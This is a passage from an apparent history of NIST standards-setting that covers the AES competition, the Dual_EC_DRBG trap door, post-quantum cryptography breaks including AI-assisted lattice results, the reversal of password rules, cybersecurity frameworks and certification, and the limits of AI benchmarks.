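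### Fifteen candidates for one standard

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a successor to DES, but many cryptographers distrusted the agency. In 1993 the US government had announced Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher for chips that would let officials recover users' keys under a court order. Five outside experts examined Skipjack and reported no significant risk that a shortcut attack could break it, but their report changed few minds. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, says the episode showed that a cipher the government designed and evaluated by itself would struggle to win acceptance. Smid ran the project to replace DES and is proud of it, but also describes the problems NIST never solved.

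In January 1997 NIST published draft criteria for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked for comments. It discussed key lengths at a public workshop that April so that nobody could say the government had picked them. In September it issued the final call for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to supply a complete description, working code and an analysis of known attacks. NIST also wanted the winning cipher to be free to use worldwide.

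NIST paid nobody to enter or to evaluate the entries. Designers competed for prestige, and academics could publish a paper by breaking an entry. Of the 21 entries, 15 were complete. Submitters came from 12 countries, according to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). When the designers presented their ciphers in August 1998, people in the audience proposed attacks on the spot. By the second conference, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15. In a straw poll there, attendees voted 77 to 1 in favour of making the Belgian cipher Rijndael a finalist and 86 to 1 against LOKI97, one of the five under attack.

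NIST named five finalists in August 1999, and nobody had found a significant weakness in any of them. These ciphers, like DES, work in rounds, and researchers test them by first attacking versions with fewer rounds. They compared the finalists by security margin, the gap between the number of rounds they could attack and the full number. By 2000 they could attack seven of the ten rounds of Rijndael with its shortest key and nine of the 32 rounds of another finalist, Serpent, though these attacks needed impossible amounts of data or computing. Serpent had the larger margin but was slower in software.

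Attacks had shortened the list of candidates, but the selection team chose the winner on speed and judgement. It considered giving each finalist a numerical score but dropped the idea because people could not agree on how to weigh the factors. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, largely because the cipher ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers. On a panel at the last conference, the finalists' designers had each named the rival they would favour, and four of the five named Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. NIST left it at 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length.

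NIST approved AES in 2001, and by 2021 it had validated more than 5,770 implementations, compared with fewer than 700 for DES. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. In July 2026 Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described a new attack, found with an AI model, on versions of AES with fewer rounds. The attack does not affect AES as people use it, because the full cipher's extra rounds provide a security margin.

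Smid's team worried that the NSA might tell NIST about a classified weakness in a candidate, so that NIST would have to reject the cipher without saying why. NIST discussed this with the NSA, found no good answer and hoped that it would not happen, and it did not happen during the AES competition.

### A generator that could have a trap door

NIST did not develop all its standards through open competitions. In 2006 it recommended four random number generators, which produce the unpredictable numbers computers use as keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can read messages encrypted with them, however good the cipher is. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

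The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. At each step the generator outputs most of the digits of *sQ* and derives its next secret number from *sP*. Suppose that whoever supplied the points chose them so that *P* = *dQ* and kept the number *d*. Then

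*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

so that person can turn one output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything that follows. Anyone else who wanted to find *d* would have to solve the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography rests. Outsiders could therefore show that a trap door was possible, but not that anybody had one.

NIST learned of this possibility in 2005, while it was working on the generator with X9, a standards committee for the financial industry. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits of each output would have dealt with both problems. The generator dropped 16 of the 256 bits, so someone who knew *d* had only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possibilities to try. Each further bit dropped would have doubled that number. The NSA said the bias needed no fix, and NIST accepted this.

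The doubts became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented them at a cryptography conference. NIST replied to a critical magazine column that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and therefore no plans to withdraw the generator. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), NIST issued 73 validation certificates for implementations of the generator between July 2008 and March 2014. To pass the conformity test, an implementation had to include the NSA's own *P* and *Q*, the numbers that critics suspected.

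In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in April 2014 (Nextgov, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, 2014).

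### The reviewers' verdict on NIST and the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the committee recruited seven experts. The results appeared in July 2014 as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. One of the seven, Edward Felten of Princeton University, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trap door. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no elliptic-curve experts on its staff at the time. Before NIST published the standard, some companies had already built products to X9's draft, and people used those products as an argument against changing it.

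NIST's staff had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trap door. They told the reviewers that the better question was "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor?" Felten pointed out that NIST could easily have removed the doubt by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony.

Felten had a similar worry about the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. A public formula generates each curve from a starting number, or seed, but the NSA supplied the seeds. If the agency secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a seed for such a curve by trying about a million of them. Felten had no evidence that it did this, but he still recommended new curves.

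The committee accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA, as the law requires, but said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. It also said that NIST should hire more cryptographers and use open competitions where appropriate. NIST (2015) said that it had changed its processes in response. Staffing remains a difficulty, and officials have told CyberScoop that recent staff losses slowed NIST's work on the queue of encryption products awaiting validation.

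### Late breaks in the post-quantum competition

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that protect most internet connections. No such machine exists yet, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one does. In 2016 NIST began a competition for replacements that run on ordinary computers and resist attacks by quantum ones.

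Sixty-nine candidates met the entry requirements in 2017. NIST kept 26 for a second round in January 2019. In July 2020 it chose seven finalists and eight alternates for a third round, and researchers later broke two of these 15.

Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. Cryptographers had known the design since 2005. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack on the smallest version of Rainbow, as configured for the second round. The attack recovered the secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

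SIKE, an alternate candidate, used maps between elliptic curves. NIST moved it into a fourth round for further study on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had published a program that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, years before SIKE was designed. Many experts had tried to break SIKE without noticing that the theorem applied, so their failures were weaker evidence of its security than they had seemed.

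Bernstein measured this in "Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes" (2023), counting a candidate as broken if its weakest version fell short of the minimum security that NIST had asked for. Attacks had broken 48 per cent of the original 69 candidates. Of those still unbroken at the end of the first round, 25 per cent had been broken since, and the figure was 36 per cent among those of them that NIST had picked for the second round. Surviving a year or two of public attack is therefore a poor guarantee of security. The figures do not prove that NIST chose badly, because researchers naturally spend more time attacking the favourites.

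The breaks came before NIST had made either scheme a standard. NIST has been running a separate search for more signature schemes since 2022, and one candidate, HAWK, got through two rounds of review. CyberScoop reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's researchers, working with an AI model, found a weakness that halved HAWK's effective key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though the newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had known of the attack since June.

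### Diversification and cryptographic agility

On 13 August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures. Both rely on module lattices, whose algebraic structure keeps keys short and calculations fast. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies only on hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. It is the more conservative choice, but its signatures are at least three times as long as ML-DSA's.

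In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC uses error-correcting codes, so a discovery about lattices that weakens ML-KEM would not necessarily weaken HQC. Its public keys and encrypted messages are roughly three to six times as long as ML-KEM's.

NIST had decided differently in 2000, when it rejected naming several winners or a runner-up for AES. Supporters of a second cipher said it would be ready if the first one failed. Manufacturers answered that customers would expect them to build in every winner, at greater cost, and some cryptographers doubted that a runner-up would survive a new attack that had broken the winner. Nearly everyone at the last AES conference preferred a single cipher. The case for several algorithms is stronger in post-quantum cryptography because the mathematics is newer and candidates have failed often.

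A backup protects only messages that people send after switching to it. Anyone who recorded earlier messages can still read them once the first scheme fails. A hybrid protects those messages too, because it combines keys from two schemes and an attacker has to break both. Suppose that each scheme has a 5 per cent chance of failing within 20 years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

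0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

But if there is a 2 per cent chance of a single discovery that breaks both, the chance of both being broken rises to about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times as high. A second scheme therefore adds much less protection if it rests on related mathematics.

Cryptographic agility means being able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) applies the idea to hardware and communication protocols as well as software. In an agile protocol, for instance, two computers start each connection by exchanging lists of the algorithms they support and choosing one that appears on both. Engineers leave room for longer keys, and organisations keep an inventory of where they use each algorithm. Without these measures, replacing an algorithm is slow, as the withdrawal of DES showed.

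Even with agility, an attacker who can tamper with the lists may trick both computers into using an old, weak algorithm, so somebody still has to remove the old ones. Moving a whole government to a new algorithm takes years, even when a good replacement is ready. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum methods, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

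### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices that an unreleased Claude model had found. It had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The panel published its response, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day.

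The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices. Let *n* be the size of each structured component of the lattice and *k* the number of components. For a fixed *k*, the time the algorithm needs grows as

*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>,

which is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. They measure security in bits, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If the work grew exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would double the number of bits. With the new algorithm, the number of bits grows roughly as (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>2</sup>, which goes from 64 to 81, an increase of only 27 per cent.

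These figures describe how fast security grows, not how much computation it would take to attack today's standards. CIRG estimated that the new algorithm would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while a full search for a DES key takes 2<sup>56</sup> steps. Older attacks need vastly less computation than the new one and are still far from feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*.

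Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. SLH-DSA and HQC do not use lattices. ML-KEM already protects connections in the Chrome and Safari browsers and messages in Signal and iMessage. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised ML-KEM users to do nothing for now, because a hurried change was more likely than the new algorithm to expose their data.

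The results affect how long people can expect to rely on structured lattices. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in them had fallen, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improved attack will work against practical key sizes. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and use hybrids and agile designs. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

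Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, found the episode reassuring because AI companies had examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best attack they found. How reassuring that is depends on how hard they tried, so CIRG asked the companies to publish what they had attempted, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. IBM had at least disclosed how much effort it spent trying to break DES.

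On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt them faster. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also plans to retire the older methods earlier than scheduled.

That urgency seems to have another cause. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken. Valsorda looked at what the guidance told operators to remove and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. One of these, P-256, comes from a seed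 that the NSA supplied. But Valsorda's list also includes Curve25519, which Bernstein designed, so even if the inference is right, the weakness need not come from the NSA's choice of seeds.

NIST is now close to the position that Smid's team feared in 1997, in which users hear that they should abandon certain methods but not what is wrong with them. Secrecy may be the right choice while millions of systems remain exposed, but it prevents outside cryptographers from checking the claim or working out which other schemes are at risk.

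### What depends on a clear test of failure

A break in cryptography is usually easy to recognise. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program and see it produce the secret key, so NIST did not need to judge the researchers' reputations or motives. SIKE's designers soon accepted that the scheme was insecure.

Much of the competition format depends on experts being able to agree on whether an attack succeeded. NIST can leave most of the evaluation to unpaid outside researchers because checking a successful attack takes far less skill than finding one. Rival designers have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and exaggerating doesn't help them because others can check their claims. A cipher's security margin is meaningful only because researchers can see exactly how many rounds an attack breaks. If experts could disagree over whether a result was a failure, as they may with tests of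 AI systems, more attackers might just produce more disputes.

Other parts of the procedure would work without such a test. A standards body in any field can publish its criteria before it sees the entries, explain its decisions, choose more than one method and plan for their replacement. NIST never had a decisive test for choosing among the AES finalists, and cryptographers accepted its choice partly because they had seen the arguments.

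Outsiders could not demonstrate the failure of Dual_EC_DRBG, because only the holder of the secret number could prove that the number existed. NIST treated the lack of proof as a reason to keep the generator. When critics have no way to prove a fault, the burden of proof has to fall on the proposer. The NSA could have met it by showing how it had chosen two points on a curve.

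## Password rules and cybersecurity frameworks, 2003 to 2026

People have to invent and remember their passwords, so a password can be easy to guess even when the encryption behind it is excellent. NIST had to write password guidance in the early 2000s, even though few researchers could study large numbers of real passwords at the time.

In December 2003 the White House budget office told federal agencies to decide how sure they had to be of a user's identity for each of their online services. It set four levels of assurance and asked NIST for technical guidance on each (NIST, 2004). NIST published a public draft of that guidance, Special Publication 800-63, in January 2004 and the first final version in June, though news reports usually date it to 2003. The lead author was William Burr, who had also written NIST's retrospective on DES. The best-known part of the guidance, Appendix A, explained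 how to estimate the strength of a password.

### Scoring a password in bits

The appendix measured password strength as entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. If a computer picks a password at random from 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities, the password has *k* bits of entropy. A password of eight characters chosen at random from the 94 on a keyboard has about 52 bits.

People do not choose at random, so Burr, Dodson and Polk (2006), in *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, the updated version, borrowed from Claude Shannon's research on English. Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text and found that each letter became easier to guess as they saw more of the text. The appendix therefore gave a password 4 bits for its first character, 2 for each of the next seven, 1.5 for each of the next twelve and 1 for each character after that. It added 6 bits if the system required capitals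 and non-alphabetic characters, and up to 6 more if the system rejected common words and passwords. An eight-character password under both rules scored

*H* = 4 + (7 × 2) + 6 + 6 = 30 bits.

The score determined how many wrong guesses a system could allow. If all 2<sup>*H*</sup> passwords were equally likely, an attacker with *G* guesses would succeed with probability *G*/2<sup>*H*</sup>. At Level 2, the higher of the two levels that allowed a password alone, this could be no more than 1 in 2<sup>14</sup>, so the limit was

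*G* = 2<sup>30</sup> ÷ 2<sup>14</sup> = 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 guesses over the life of the password.

A system that locked an account for a day after six failed guesses and required a new password every two years would allow only 4,380 guesses at each password, well within the limit.

Under NIST's earlier appendix, the password "Password1!" scores 21 bits for its ten characters and 6 for mixing character types. The total of 27 bits implies that an attacker would have to search 134 million equally likely possibilities. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to its current guidance, uses the same password to show what is wrong with such rules. Someone who would have chosen "password" capitalizes the first letter and adds "1!" to the end, and attackers know this. A good dictionary check would have rejected the password, but the earlier appendix awarded the 6 bits for mixed characters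 whether or not there was such a check.

### A big assumption

In the January 2004 draft of *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication*, Burr, Polk and Dodson admitted that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose under particular rules". NIST wanted more, but system administrators were reluctant to share it. Burr's team called it "a big assumption" that passwords resembled English text and warned readers to treat the scores as a very rough rule of thumb.

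NIST also predicted that users would put the capital first and the symbol last, or swap "s" for "$", and that they would stick the password to their monitor if the rules were too strict. The 6-bit bonus for mixed characters was supposed to allow for this, but it still assumed that they made an attacker's work 64 times harder, which nobody had measured. NIST also loosened the pass mark between the draft and the final version, raising the acceptable chance of a successful attack at Level 2 from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 16,384, so on paper the same eight-character password could withstand four times as many guesses.

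Burr later said he had looked for empirical data but found none, and had been under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*.

### How a rule of thumb became an audit item

NIST wrote the guidance for federal agencies, and nobody else had to follow it, but many private companies copied it. The trade press passed its guessing limits on to government IT staff, for instance in Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005). In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that any other document had influenced password policies as much. The rules spread more widely than the warnings that the estimates were rough.

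Mixed-character rules suit auditors because they can check in a minute whether a login page requires a capital letter and a symbol, whereas to find out whether the staff's passwords resist guessing, they would have to try to crack them. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, first published in December 2004, required passwords to contain both letters and digits and to be changed every 90 days. Card companies impose the standard by contract, so shops had to follow these rules even if they thought them pointless.

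NIST gets too much of the blame for the 90-day password rule. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) attributed the figure to Burr's appendix, as many journalists did, but the examples there have people changing passwords every two or ten years. Regular password changes were also much older than NIST's guidance. In 1985, the Department of Defense recommended changing passwords at least once a year. NIST added a calculation in which changing passwords more often gave an attacker fewer guesses at each one.

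### What stolen passwords revealed

The missing data came from a theft in December 2009, when an attacker took more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks. The passwords ended up online. Weir and colleagues ranked five million of them by popularity and tried them in that order as guesses against a separate million.

For passwords of at least eight characters with no other rules, the NIST score was 18 bits. At Level 1, where an attacker's chance of success was supposed to stay below 1 in 1,024, that score allowed 256 guesses. Those guesses cracked 6 per cent of the passwords, about 60 times the limit. NIST had recommended a dictionary check against this kind of attack, so the comparison is a little unfair. But even after Weir and colleagues banned the 50,000 most popular passwords, the permitted number of guesses cracked nearly nine times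 as many passwords as NIST's limit allowed.

The scores could also be wrong in the other direction. By NIST's formula, 50,000 guesses should have cracked 76 per cent of passwords with seven or more characters, but they cracked just over a quarter. A few passwords are extremely popular and a great many are rare, so an attacker cracks many passwords at first and then slows down. No change to the number of bits per character can make the formula fit that pattern. Bonneau's *The science of guessing*, a study of almost 70 million Yahoo users, went further and concluded that no sample of realistic size is large enough to estimate the kind of entropy for which NIST had set a minimum.

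The RockYou passwords also showed the habits that Burr's team had predicted. Among those that mixed digits with other characters, 77 per cent had the digits at the end. In passwords with seven letters and at least one capital, people had nearly always capitalised either all the letters or only the first.

Mixed-character rules do make passwords harder to guess. Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, in *Guess again (and again and again)*, had volunteers create 12,000 passwords under different policies and calculated how soon cracking software would guess them. After trillions of guesses, the software had cracked 63 per cent of the passwords that only had to be eight characters long. Requiring four types of character and a dictionary check cut that to 26.4 per cent. Requiring only a length of 16 characters cut it to 14.6 per cent, and by many measures people found that policy easier to use. NIST's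 method gave both of these stricter policies the same score, 30 bits of entropy. Their ranking depends on how many guesses an attacker can make. After a billion guesses, the software had cracked 1.4 per cent of passwords under the mixed-character policy and 9.5 per cent under the 16-character one.

### Guessing the next password from the last one

The usual argument for regular password changes is that they lock out a thief who already has the password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reported the first large-scale test of this. The University of North Carolina made its staff and students change their passwords every three months, and gave the researchers scrambled copies of the old passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts. The researchers cracked as many as they could. For 7,752 accounts, they had at least one known password and a later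 one to look for.

They then wrote a program that made small changes to the known password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". It learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes were most common, and the researchers tested it on the rest. A thief who could make unlimited guesses on a private computer would have found the later password in 41 per cent of cases, in under three seconds on average. Someone guessing at the login page would have got into 13 per cent of the accounts within five tries and 18 per cent within ten.

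These accounts probably had weaker passwords than average, because the researchers could include an account only after cracking one of its passwords. Expiry also worked in the other 59 per cent of cases, at least against this program. Still, that is a small benefit for making everyone at a university invent four passwords a year, and a thief who wants to do damage at once does not need the next password.

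### The reversal, and the organisations that have not followed it

NIST revised the guidance in 2011 and 2013 but kept the entropy table. In June 2017 it dropped the table and advised that systems "should not" require mixtures of characters or periodic changes. Systems now had to compare each new password with a list of common and stolen ones, limit the number of failed attempts, and force a change if there was evidence of compromise. Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, pointed out that the rewrite largely followed British government guidance from 2015. "Much of what I did I now regret," Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2017.

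NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice into a prohibition. Systems "shall not" require mixed characters or periodic password changes. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection for an account, or eight if the user also needs something else, such as a code from a phone. The 15-character minimum fits the evidence from Kelley's experiment reasonably well, though the volunteers were not protecting anything valuable.

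Many organisations still enforce the old rules. Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University tested 120 of the most popular English-language websites for a 2022 paper, five years after the reversal. They found that 54 sites still required particular types of character and 71 accepted all 40 weak passwords they tried, although NIST now considered screening out weak passwords more important than requiring character types. Sign-up pages don't show how often employers make staff change their passwords, and good figures on that are scarce. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, calling it "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value".

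Contracts have been slower to change. PCI DSS began to allow alternatives to the 90-day rule only in its 2022 edition, and it still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits. An organisation cannot comply with both PCI DSS and NIST's 2025 rules on the same accounts. This looks like lock-in, because a better criterion has been public for years, adopting it takes little more than a change of settings, and the main obstacle is that external audits still require the old one. Competition seems to help. Kelley and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the strictest password policies often belonged to organisations that did not have to compete on customer service, rather than to those with the most to protect.

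### A framework without pass marks

NIST took a very different approach in its Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2013 President Obama ordered the agency to develop voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and it published the first version a year later. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, is for organisations of every kind.

The Framework groups security work into six functions. In a hospital guarding against ransomware, Govern covers the board's decisions about who is responsible for security and how much risk to accept. Identify covers listing the hospital's computers and data and the threats to them. Protect covers access controls and backups, and Detect covers noticing an intruder. Respond covers containing the attack, and Recover covers getting the wards' systems running again.

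NIST divides the functions into 106 outcomes. One is "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated", which doesn't specify a minimum password length or a limit on wrong guesses. For methods, NIST refers readers to other documents, including its own catalogue of security controls and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

The hospital writes a current profile of the outcomes it achieves now and a target profile of the outcomes it wants. The difference between the two becomes its work plan. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from Partial, where it deals with risks as they come up, to Adaptive, where it keeps adjusting to new threats. NIST does not expect every organization to reach the top tier.

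This design makes the Framework easy to adopt, because an organisation can start from whatever it already does and cannot fail. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to the Framework or a similar document. The same design makes the Framework easy to revise. When NIST reversed its password advice, the Framework's outcomes did not need to change, because they had never included the old advice. NIST later used a similar form for its AI Risk Management Framework.

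But following the Framework proves very little about an organization's security. A hospital can set a modest target, meet it and truthfully claim to use the Framework. Its login page could accept a weak password such as "Password1!" and still authenticate users. NIST does not certify anyone, so an outsider who wants to know how secure the hospital is has to read its profile and check whether it is accurate.

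There is also little evidence about the Framework's results. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that organisations it interviewed credited the Framework with improvements. But the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had not collected data on improvements across their sectors, and most had no way to find out how widely organisations used the Framework.

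### Does certification reduce harm?

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, sets requirements that firms must meet to be certified. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malicious software. Firms must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. The scheme's current password rules are close to NIST's and do not require users to mix character types or change passwords regularly. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, which an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. Some government contracts require a certificate.

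Researchers at Lancaster University tested the five controls on paper against 200 known vulnerabilities exploitable over the internet, using the networks of four small firms as models. They found that the controls would fully or partly deal with nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls address common attacks, but the researchers assumed that firms apply them everywhere and left out attacks that need more skill.

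Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. The British government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. The figure does not show whether organisations with and without the controls were alike in size, trade or insurance cover. Differences in cover matter because a certificate can come with a small insurance policy of its own. A firm may also suffer an attack without making a claim.

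The larger problem is selection, since the firms that seek a certificate may already be more careful. Suppose that careful firms have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year and careless ones 5 per cent, and that certification has no effect at all. If 90 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 20 per cent of the others are, the claim rates are

certified: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 per cent;
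uncertified: (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 5) = 4.2 per cent.

If careful firms are more likely to get certified, certified firms could make 67 per cent fewer claims without the certificate having any effect. But even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, careless firms would have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones for selection alone to produce a 92 per cent gap. That is a big difference, so the controls probably do some good, but the 92 per cent figure doesn't measure how much.

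Kelley's password experiment gives a rare measurement of this effect. Some participants chose passwords that met the strictest rules without being asked, and the software cracked 25.8 per cent of these, compared with 40.9 per cent of the passwords created when the rules were compulsory. Judging the policy only by people who met it voluntarily would have made it look much more effective than it was.

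A certificate can also attract untrustworthy firms. Benjamin Edelman's "Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications" (2009) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet. In 2021, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed the statistical research on cyber risk and noted studies in which firms with more security measures reported more incidents. Firms that attract attackers buy more protection, and firms with better monitoring detect more attacks.

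One way to avoid the problem of careful firms selecting themselves is to look at firms that were required to get certified. The wealth manager St. James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus of the roughly 2,800 small businesses in its partner network, and reported about 80 per cent fewer security incidents afterwards. However, other things may have changed over the same period, and the company was reporting on its own policy. A government that pays for some small firms to get certified could produce better evidence by choosing them at random from the applicants, then comparing their losses with those of the applicants who were not chosen.

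## What AI safety tests can measure, 2018 to 2026

Researchers usually test an AI system by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and scoring the answers. Benchmarks quickly become too easy. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks published in April 2018, was meant to be hard, but by the summer of 2019 the best systems had passed the human score. A standards committee needs a test that stays useful for longer. It also needs the same four things as a committee setting tip-over tests for chests of drawers: an agreed property, a test that measures it, results that a second laboratory can reproduce, and a pass mark tied to harm.

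### Fixed tasks with known answers

Some AI systems come close to meeting all four conditions. In 2018 NIST tested 127 face recognition programs on a database of 26.6 million photographs. With the best software, 0.2 per cent of searches failed to find the right person, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. Everyone agrees on what a correct match is, NIST knows who is in each photograph, and it can run the same program on the same pictures again. An airport and a police force may need different pass marks, but both can use NIST's figures to set their own.

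A program can have a low overall error rate and still fail often for one group of people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Such a gap is easy to measure, but people disagree about which gaps a fairness criterion should forbid.

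Very small systems allow even stronger checks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 artificial neurons. A program can divide up all the possible inputs to a network that small and calculate exactly what share of them leads to a failure. The calculation took hours, and on slightly larger networks the program had not finished after a day. A sampling method called RoMA, which Levy helped to develop, came within 1 per cent of the exact answer in under 16 minutes.

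Much of an AI system's security is ordinary computer security. An assessor can check who may log in to the servers and whether the operator has installed the latest security updates, as Cyber Essentials Plus assessors already do.

### Properties that nobody has pinned down

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no fixed task and no complete list of right answers. People want to know whether such a model will deceive its users or help a terrorist, but researchers do not agree on how to define deception in a model, let alone score it.

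In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), concluded that methods for measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It found that existing tests often measure abstract concepts such as deception poorly, that good test scores may not carry over to real use, and that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to criticise tests that their own companies rely on.

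For a systematic review, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These checks matter because a score of 80 per cent on a 500-question benchmark has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a rival model that scores 82 per cent may be no better.

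Even a carefully measured score may only rank models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement or a very large one. A standard could still require a new version to score no lower than the old one, but a pass mark of 70 would be much harder to justify.

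### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has tried to build a better scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance that the model succeeds is

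*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If *b* is 1, it reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of under seven hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of about 16 minutes. People who have to rely on the model will care more about the 16-minute figure than the 27-hour one, which may matter to people who worry about what a model could do.

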